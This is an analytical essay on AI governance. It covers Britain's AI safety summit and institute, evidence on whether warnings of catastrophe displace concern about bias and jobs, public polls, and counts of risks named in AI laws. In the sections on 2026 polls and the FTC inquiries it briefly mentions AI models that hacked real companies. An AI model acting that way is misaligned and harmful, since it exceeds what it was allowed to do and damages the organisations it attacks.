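By June 2023, AI safety was a priority for the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and two weeks later he announced a global summit on the subject. The timing suggests that the executives influenced him, but other events may have done so too. GPT-4 had come out in March, and between the meeting and the announcement, hundreds of researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading international role after it left the EU, and a summit on a new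 danger gave it one without obliging him to pass a law.

Sunak relied on two technology investors. One of them, Ian Hogarth, became chair of the government's AI taskforce in June. In an April essay for the Financial Times, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", he had disclosed that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. These included Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would want to test. The government said that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. This was a stronger safeguard than an American ethics waiver, although selling shares doesn't change a person's friendships or opinions.

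Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company that has backed hundreds of start-ups. He also chaired the government's agency for high-risk research. His business interests were broader than Hogarth's stake in Anthropic and harder to connect with a particular policy. Start-ups might gain from public spending on computing and from light regulation, but little from a summit about the dangers of models that only a few large companies could afford to train.

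In September the government said that the summit would concentrate on misuse of advanced AI and loss of control over it. It called bias and misinformation important but left them to other forums. By late October, the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed societal harms as a third subject. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 campaign groups, trade unions and individuals signed a letter protesting that the event ignored harms such as unfair dismissal by algorithm. The agenda became a little broader, perhaps because of complaints like these.

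The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm and mentioned fairness, bias and privacy. The guests included academics and civil-society groups, but according to Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, officials and journalists paid attention almost entirely to the chief executives. Sunak ended the event by interviewing Musk on stage.

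Developers agreed to let governments test new models, but only voluntarily, and Sunak had said a few days earlier that Britain would not "rush to regulate". If the companies warned of catastrophe to get rules that would shut out competitors, they failed, because there were no rules. The main result was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. It gave the government its own experts, who can check some of what companies claim. Advisers probably made their largest difference here, because Hogarth knew whom to hire and could persuade them to leave well-paid jobs, whereas many ministers could have held a summit.

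### A narrower remit and a missing bill

The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept both men. It asked Clifford for a plan to make the most of AI, and in January 2025 he delivered the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Its 50 recommendations included far more computing power for researchers, special zones for data centres, copyright rules that would make it easier to train models, and continued support for the AI Safety Institute. Ministers backed the plan and made Clifford the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities.

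On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. It would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including images of child abuse. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the renaming did little to reduce its work on fairness. But the institute's original plans had included research on AI's effects on society, and the government was now telling the institute's staff and the public that bias was not its responsibility.

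American politics explains the timing better than any adviser's influence does. Three days before the renaming, Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation at the AI summit in Paris, where Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration. Prime Minister Keir Starmer was about to visit Washington. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The agreement is a reason to watch how the institute treats Anthropic's models, but there is no sign that the company asked for the change.

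The two advisers stayed while the government's priorities changed. Clifford helped to organise a summit on catastrophic risks for Sunak and then wrote a plan for growth for Starmer. Hogarth chaired the taskforce and the institute under both governments. If the advisers' own convictions had set the agenda, it should have changed less when the ministers did. This suggests that the advisers mostly affected how the government pursued its aims, though they may also have helped each prime minister to choose those aims.

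Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers planned a bill that would turn the companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they would wait at least another year and write a wider bill that also dealt with copyright. Birhane and colleagues still listed the bill as delayed in 2026. The delay benefited companies that preferred voluntary testing, but musicians, writers and publishers also contributed to it by fighting the government over the use of their work to train models.

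The same sentence of the manifesto also included a promise to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament made creating them an offence in June 2025.

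## Experiments and surveys: does attention to catastrophe displace other concerns?

### The crowding-out claim

In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors criticised the open letter calling for a pause in AI training for steering discussion towards imagined future systems and ignoring present harm, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American later that year. The editors of Nature also argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. The House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

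The claim is that present harms get less attention than they would if nobody had warned of catastrophe. This could be true of the public, who might worry less about biased hiring software after reading about extinction. It could be true of policymakers, who might hold a hearing on bioweapons instead of one on tenant screening. Or it could be true of budgets, if money for auditing lenders' software goes to testing frontier models. Voters could keep worrying about both kinds of harm while a committee runs out of hearing days, so evidence about the public, policymakers or budgets is only weak evidence about the other two.

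*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and disputes each one. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more investment need not reduce work on present harms. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from those harms, but they can do so without mentioning catastrophe.

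### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best test of the claim about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants;
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons;
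- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential threats, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

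Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, testing them at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four apparent discoveries by luck.

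| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
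| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential threats made people take those threats more seriously. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm were also increases, although only one was clearly distinguishable from zero. If anything, alarm about existential threats seems to have made people more concerned about immediate harms too.

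The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed the usual threshold for significance and didn't recur in Study 3. The unadjusted p-value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the two studies' results. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated them all. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. A small loss of concern is therefore still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

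In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

The experiments measured the effect of a few minutes' reading. Years of front-page warnings might work differently, perhaps because editors would have less room for other stories. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced them only for gender and ideology. The most important limitation is that participants didn't have to choose between concerns. They could rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas newspaper editors have limited space on the front page and senators have limited time. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes makes the appropriately cautious claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"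 come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Independent replications are hard to find. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. The survey measured how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was and how high a priority they gave to preventing one, but not whether they cared less about other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, which would make such warnings a rather poor way to distract the public from other concerns.

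### Why legislators may behave differently

A legislator's staff have a fixed number of hours. For an aide who divides AI work between catastrophe and everything else,

change in time for other AI harms = change in total time for AI − change in time for catastrophe.

Suppose a senator's aide spends 10 hours a week on AI, 4 of them on catastrophe and 6 on other harms. News of a hacking incident then adds 5 hours of work on catastrophe. If the total stays at 10 hours, other harms get 1 hour. If the senator decides that AI now deserves 15 hours, other harms keep their 6, and the extra 5 come from issues such as farming or transport. Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out policymakers' work on other AI harms therefore depends largely on whether the warnings increase the total time spent on AI, which Hoes and Gilardi had no reason to measure.

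*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly concludes that their finding counts against a simple version of the claim that attention to catastrophe displaces individuals' other concerns. It says the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

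No published experiment appears to have tested whether warnings of catastrophe change officials' or their staff's interest in discrimination or deployment harms. The closest is a field experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and some only described the think tank. The researchers then recorded whether anyone clicked on the material, registered for a webinar, or attended it.

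Stories increased engagement by 34%, and expert information increased it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 3% of offices had responded to the plain email, about 4% would have responded to a story. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, according to The Living Library. Ethical and economic messages did equally well, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this held for both parties.

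The result suggests that people who campaign about discrimination can get an office's attention as easily as people who talk about China. But a click is a very small commitment, and the experiment doesn't show whether an office that took up one subject then dropped another. A direct test would be to send half the offices a briefing on AI-designed pathogens, then offer every office one further briefing and compare how many in each half chose hiring bias.

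Even ordinary surveys of policymakers are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which analyses surveys from 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which covered 690 local officials.

### Budgets

There is even less evidence on whether attention to catastrophic risk diverts money from other concerns. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom prioritize catastrophic risk, argues that this attention has probably not drawn resources away from work on present harms. The effect depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If a foundation moves $10 million from malaria to AI safety, groups that audit hiring software lose nothing. But if a fund with $10 million for AI policy moves half of it to catastrophic risk, those groups could lose up to $5 million.

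Government spending on catastrophic risks may or may not displace spending on other concerns. Britain's AI Security Institute may have moved money within AI policy when it turned away from bias in 2025. But a defence agency that starts testing models for cyberattacks would probably not otherwise have spent that money on fair lending. Researchers would have to trace the budgets of particular agencies and funders over several years to settle the question.

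### Influential people and the public

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared the public's hopes and fears about AI with those of the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in the field. They extracted the influencers' hopes and fears from the magazine's interviews and surveyed 330 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

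Job loss was the most common theme among both the public and the influencers. After that, the public worried mostly about irresponsible use and misinformation, and the influencers mostly about privacy, irresponsible use and global conflict.

The researchers also took 20 hopes and 20 fears from the interviews and showed each participant ten random pairs. Participants imagined looking back from ten years in the future and chose what they wished "we spent the money on". This made them choose between aims, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not.

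| Public's rank, out of 40 | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Make AI uphold human rights |
| 3 | Keep AI under human oversight |
| 6 | Prevent AI from destroying humanity |
| 9 | Keep AI from centralising power in few hands |
| 30 | Remove bias from AI used in hiring |
| 34 | Avoid the use of AI to develop new pathogens |
| 39 | Avoid AI-driven competition between democracies and authoritarian states |
| 40 | Avoid strict regulation slowing AI down |

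The rankings could be used to argue that the public cares more about catastrophe than about fairness, or the opposite. Preventing AI from killing very large numbers of people ranked 6th and preventing biased hiring 30th, but protecting rights ranked 1st and preventing AI from helping to create a new pathogen 34th. People seem to favour broad aims over specific ones, even when the specific aim is an obvious part of the broad one. For example, a new pathogen is among the likelier ways for AI to kill very large numbers of people, and biased hiring violates a right.

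The ranks are also imprecise. At most 3,300 votes covered 780 possible pairs, about four per pair, and each aim appeared in roughly 165 contests. Participants had read the views of at least five influencers before they voted, which may have affected their choices.

To compare groups, Moreira and colleagues gave each set of influencers a misalignment score:

score = sum of (mentions × rank) ÷ total mentions,

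where rank runs from 0 for the public's top aim to 1 for its bottom one. A group that mentioned the aim ranked 6th three times and the aim ranked 36th once would score (3 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.90) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.34. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Young influencers and academics came closest to the public, while older influencers, billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley were further away. The billionaires were optimistic about productivity and leisure, where much of the public feared losing work. There were only about 11 of them, however, so one or two interviews could have moved their score noticeably.

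The paper's data don't fully support its claim that influencers emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. Interviews can't reveal that motive, and only 31% of the people on the list came from industry. The public also wanted regulation, since it ranked strict guardrails for AI fourth.

### Experts and the public

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions about AI. The Next Web reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. The public was also more likely to expect fewer jobs, at 64% compared with 39% of experts. But 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions, and more than half of each worried that government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

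People outside the industry also fear large-scale harm from AI. *Local US officials' views* cites a study in which American voters considered society-wide risks from AI both more likely and more severe than experts did. This counts against the idea that technologists persuaded an unworried public to fear catastrophe, although voters may have picked up the fear from technologists' warnings.

### What Americans want from government in 2026

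Support for more AI regulation is broad. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (Navigator Research, 2026, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a similar majority and distrust of large technology companies across party lines. In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called federal action extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

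These totals don't show what people want regulated, but three other surveys give a better indication. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted in late September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives approximate shares for each priority in that poll. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July how AI would affect different parts of life. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers decisions in which discrimination is a common concern.

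| Priority | What the survey asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | How important is it for government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important | Fortune |
| Catastrophic risk mixed with deployment harms | Is "cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons, and AI threatening humanity" among your top two concerns? | 44% yes | Navigator Research |
| Fairness | Should AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority? | Under 10% yes; 45–54% want no AI in such decisions | Rutgers |
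| Open-weight models | No question in the reported results | None | None |
| Deployment harms: jobs | How important is it for government to protect US workers? | About 80% extremely or very important | Fortune |
| Deployment harms: jobs | Are job losses, an AI stock bubble and a possible crash among your top two concerns? | 35% yes | Navigator Research |
| Deployment harms: privacy | What impact will AI have on "personal privacy and data security" over 10 years? | 69% negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
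| Deployment harms: children | What impact will AI have on "children's safety online" over 10 years? | 61% negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Deployment harms: fake content and lost skills | Are fake content, dependence on AI and students' missing skills among your top two concerns? | 35% yes | Navigator Research |

The table doesn't support a single ranking of concerns, because the results depend so much on wording. The top concern in Navigator Research's poll was an answer option that covered both phone scams and the end of humanity. If half of the 44% who chose it had scams and ordinary cyberattacks in mind, splitting the option in two might have left each part with 22%, below both jobs and fake content. In the AP-NORC poll, where people rated each priority separately, human control and workers' jobs tied. "Human control" is also ambiguous, since it could mean stopping a superintelligence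 from escaping or having a bank employee review a loan refusal.

The choice of survey questions obscures concern about fairness more than any other concern. Neither the AP-NORC poll nor the Annenberg survey includes an item on discrimination, so their results can't show whether the public considers it a priority. The Rutgers figures suggest that people feel strongly about the kinds of decisions in which discrimination occurs, but someone might oppose automated parole for reasons other than bias. The survey item closest to open weights is preventing the concentration of power, which ranks ninth in Moreira and colleagues' list of aims. Supporters of open release would cite it in support of their position, but respondents could equally have been thinking of antitrust law.

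Some pollsters include an argument in the question. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter rules when told that the United States might lose its lead. This is a more demanding test of support for regulation than asking whether AI needs more of it without mentioning a drawback.

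The polls also give a rough check on whether some concerns crowd out others. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Since people could pick only five, AI must have replaced other issues on some lists. But among AI priorities, protecting workers was about as popular as human control in late September, after weeks of news about models that had hacked real companies. Concern about jobs clearly hadn't collapsed, though nobody can say whether it had slipped without an earlier poll that used the same questions.

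### Where executives and the public differ

No survey has asked a representative group of AI executives these questions, so the comparison rests on what executives say and sign. They and the public agree most about control. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. Executives also share the public's fear about jobs. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. But the September 2026 accord, as reported, doesn't mention employment.

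Companies and the public differ more sharply over China. Companies cite it constantly, but slightly fewer than half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll called competing with it a highly important goal for AI policy, the lowest figure Fortune reports for any priority. Harms to privacy and children's safety are among those the public most expects, but the accord as reported mentions neither issue.

The public also doubts executives' intentions. In May 2026, 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, according to CBS News (2026). Most also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine. When Navigator Research asked respondents to name up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 21% included AI companies and 48% included independent experts.

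A gap between executives' priorities and the public's doesn't show which group is right. Biological weapons are prominent in companies' safety plans and the public ranked them 34th out of 40, but few people can judge how much a model would help someone make one. On privacy and their children's safety, people have direct experience of the products, so officials who hear mainly from developers have more reason to worry that they are missing something.

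## Counts of what AI laws and policies cover

Several research groups have sorted laws, bills and official guidance by the risks they mention, to count how often governments write about each one.

### A thousand documents

The largest count uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by the Georgetown research centre CSET. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 950 of its documents. By March 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covered more than 1,000, most of them American.

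A language model scores how fully each document covers each of 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it covers the risk in a few sentences, and 3 means it sets out clear measures, usually in at least a paragraph. The team picked the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers, but the comparison used only six documents.

Across all the mapped documents, the best-covered risks include security flaws in AI systems, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are the welfare of AI systems, harmful interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power, and environmental harm. "Governance failure" also scored near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model used to rate the documents misapplied that category. The model also tends to count a document as covering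 a risk when it merely uses the language of governance.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows ten of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
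| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |

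More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and those that mention discrimination are more likely to cover it in detail. This is some evidence against the claim that warnings about loss of control pushed fairness off the federal agenda. But the count combines six years, so it would not show any fall in attention to discrimination after President Trump took office in January 2025. It also ends before the White House turned to safety, so it excludes the accord of September 2026. It does not measure attention to open-weight models, because the list contains only harms.

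Which risks get the most coverage depends on which documents are counted. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks. Alignment and control risks scored highest, though they averaged only 1.04, while job displacement and the loss of mental skills got less attention. The 21 documents were chosen partly for their relevance to frontier AI and include Anthropic's safety policy, which helps explain why frontier risks scored well. One of those risks ranks near the bottom in the federal documents, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models.

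### State bills and state laws

The federal count includes bills as well as laws, and most bills never become law. Congress enacted only 147 AI-related laws between January 2020 and March 2025, according to CSET, and many of these are single sections of much larger acts.

State tallies usually separate bills introduced from bills enacted. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, more than 1,000 of them by most counts, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted only bills that could affect companies' use or development of AI and found 210 in 42 states, of which 20 passed. In both counts about one bill in ten passed, so the number of bills introduced mostly measures what legislators wanted to be seen working on.

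By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, two had laws on frontier models, and only Colorado had a broad law on AI discrimination. These counts don't suggest that legislators were preoccupied with catastrophic risks. Deepfake laws are easy to pass, though, partly because a legislator can write one in a page or two.

The 2025 total counts a North Dakota law against using an AI-powered robot to stalk someone as one law, the same as California's frontier AI law.

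### Dividing attention by harm

A raw count can't show neglect, since some risks deserve more attention than others. One simple correction is to divide a risk's share of official attention by its share of recorded harm:

attention ratio = share of mentions in documents ÷ share of recorded incidents.

A ratio below 1 means that the risk gets less attention than its share of incidents would suggest.

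Hung and colleagues' 684 documents contain 2,361 mentions of risks, counting one mention for each risk a document covers and leaving out governance failure, which the model misread. Discrimination takes up two of their categories, unfair treatment (87 mentions) and systems that work worse for some groups (84), so its share is 171 ÷ 2,361, or 7.2%. *Visible to the Court* (2026) gives shares of incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that uses submissions from volunteers and experts. Discrimination accounts for 147 of those incidents, or 14.9%. The ratio of its share of mentions to its share of incidents is 7.2 ÷ 14.9 = 0.49.

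| Risk | Share of mentions | Share of incidents | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation of human work | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.4 |
| Privacy and security | 21.9% | 7.7% | 2.8 |
| System safety and failures | 25.2% | 26.4% | 0.95 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 5.5% | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Discrimination | 7.2% | 14.9% | 0.49 |

Discrimination ranks last, which supports critics who say governments neglect it. But the top row is misleading. Only 16 of the 684 documents mention AI replacing artists and writers, and none covers it in detail, yet the ratio implies that governments pay the subject more than three times too much attention. The ratio is high only because the database held just two such incidents, since an illustrator who stops getting commissions has no single event to report.

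The ratios also depend on the choice of database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases, one of which gathers news reports automatically, and found 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. System safety and failures made up 13% of them, which would double that risk's ratio to 1.9. Malicious use, which includes fraud, made up 43% of the incidents but gets 17% of the mentions in federal documents, for a ratio of 0.40. On this larger set of incidents, malicious use therefore looks at least as neglected as discrimination does on the smaller one.

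### How harms drop out of the record

An incident has to pass several stages before anyone can count it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then a database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Small differences at each stage add up. If a deepfake of a celebrity has a 90% chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all six is

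0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

If a biased loan decision has a 50% chance of passing each of six steps, its chance of entering the database is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The database would then hold 34 deepfakes for every biased decision, even if the two were equally common. The real percentages are unknown, but sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim fairly clearly gets in far more easily than slow or hidden harm. The 0.49 figure for discrimination may therefore be too favorable to governments.

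*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone reports.

### Two other yardsticks

The public ranks these risks very differently. In the October 2026 Navigator Research poll, respondents chose their top two concerns from a list. If everyone chose two, an item that 35% of respondents picked received 17.5% of all choices. The table pairs three of the items with the most similar risks in the federal documents.

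| Item in the poll | Share of choices | Share of mentions | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, scams, weapons and AI threatening humanity | 22% | 18.3% | 0.83 |
| Fake content, dependence on AI and missing skills | 17.5% | 11.8% | 0.67 |
| Job losses, a stock bubble and a crash | 17.5% | 2.2% | 0.13 |

Harm to people's work has by far the lowest ratio here, although it had the highest when the yardstick was incidents. The two tables group risks slightly differently, and matching poll items with risks takes some judgement. For example, if "fake content" includes organised disinformation, the middle ratio rises to almost 1. But no reasonable matching would bring the ratio for jobs close to 1. Discrimination has no row because the pollsters didn't offer it as a separate choice.

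*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a third measure for comparison, a late 2025 survey of 272 experts. They rated the same 24 risks over the next five years in three anonymous rounds, and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. They judged the most severe risks to be dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

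They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe if governments and companies took practical precautions. It stayed above 10% for five risks, and three of these are among the least covered in the federal documents: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. At most ten documents out of 684 offer detailed measures against any of the three.

These probabilities are high partly because the survey defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. American agencies usually value a life at over $10 million in cost-benefit analyses, so a million deaths would equal a loss of over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold. It is much more plausible that AI-driven unemployment could cost $100 billion than that it could do harm on the scale of a million deaths. The ranking of the risks is therefore more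 useful than the percentages.

### Are deskilling and addiction overlooked?

*Brainrot* claims that AI developers and researchers ignore deskilling and addiction, which is the most specific recent claim of neglect. It measures attention with keyword searches. Documents that seven developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025 regularly mentioned discrimination, harmful content and, increasingly, cyberattacks and weapons, but rarely mentioned mental skills or mental health. Of roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, only ten dealt with mental skills or mental health. The search found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction.

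Those figures describe companies and computer scientists, not governments. US federal documents give the wider subject somewhat more attention. Overreliance and unsafe use appears in 82 of them, nearly as many as unfair discrimination, and 24 of the 82 set out detailed measures. But the category is broad, and would include a rule telling doctors to double-check an AI diagnosis, which has little to do with addiction.

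The evidence of real harm is stronger for deskilling. *Brainrot* cites a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they had got used to working with it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. Other things may have changed over the same months, but the drop is large and the skill matters. In a study of 52 novice programmers, those who had AI help understood the code less well afterwards. Two large surveys linked reliance on AI with less critical thinking, though the reason may be that people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

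The evidence on addiction comes mostly from surveys of people who already use chatbots heavily. A four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users found that those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness could cause heavy use as well as result from it. Generative AI addiction is not a recognised diagnosis, and *Brainrot* concedes that nobody has good data on how common it is. *Brainrot* therefore makes a good case for more research on addiction and a somewhat stronger case on deskilling, which employers and medical regulators could already start to measure.

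### Old laws and enforced duties

AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. This omission matters a lot for finance, which experts rated extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Fewer than 30% of the federal documents on any group of risks mention finance, but Hung and colleagues point out that the sector is already heavily regulated, so a bank's lending software may face stricter rules than a count of AI documents suggests.

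One enforced legal duty can also have more effect than many documents. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies for collecting their fingerprints or facial measurements without consent. It doesn't mention AI, but Facebook's users won a $650 million settlement under it, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved the deal. New York City's bias-audit law, by contrast, does appear in counts of AI rules. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that 18 had posted an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking it.

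Counting documents equally hides such differences. In the federal set, a major executive order counts the same as a section of a flood-monitoring act that sets up a hydrology research fellowship and lists AI as a possible topic.

### Investigations, lawsuits and budgets

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force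 changes to its models' design.

The commission is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so these inquiries don't add to a count of AI laws, but they may put more pressure on developers than most of the documents in the count. They also make priorities harder to separate, because a consumer protection agency is asking about models that hacked other organisations. In September 2025 the same agency ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children, which is plainly a question about deployment harm.

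By contrast, enforcement against discrimination has weakened. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, whose software had automatically rejected older applicants. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. The EEOC then decided to close its complaints based on disparate impact alone. Bias in software is mostly a matter of disparate impact, since an employer can buy a program without knowing that it marks down older people. The law on disparate impact hasn't changed, but the EEOC, the main federal agency that enforced it at work, has largely stepped back from doing so.

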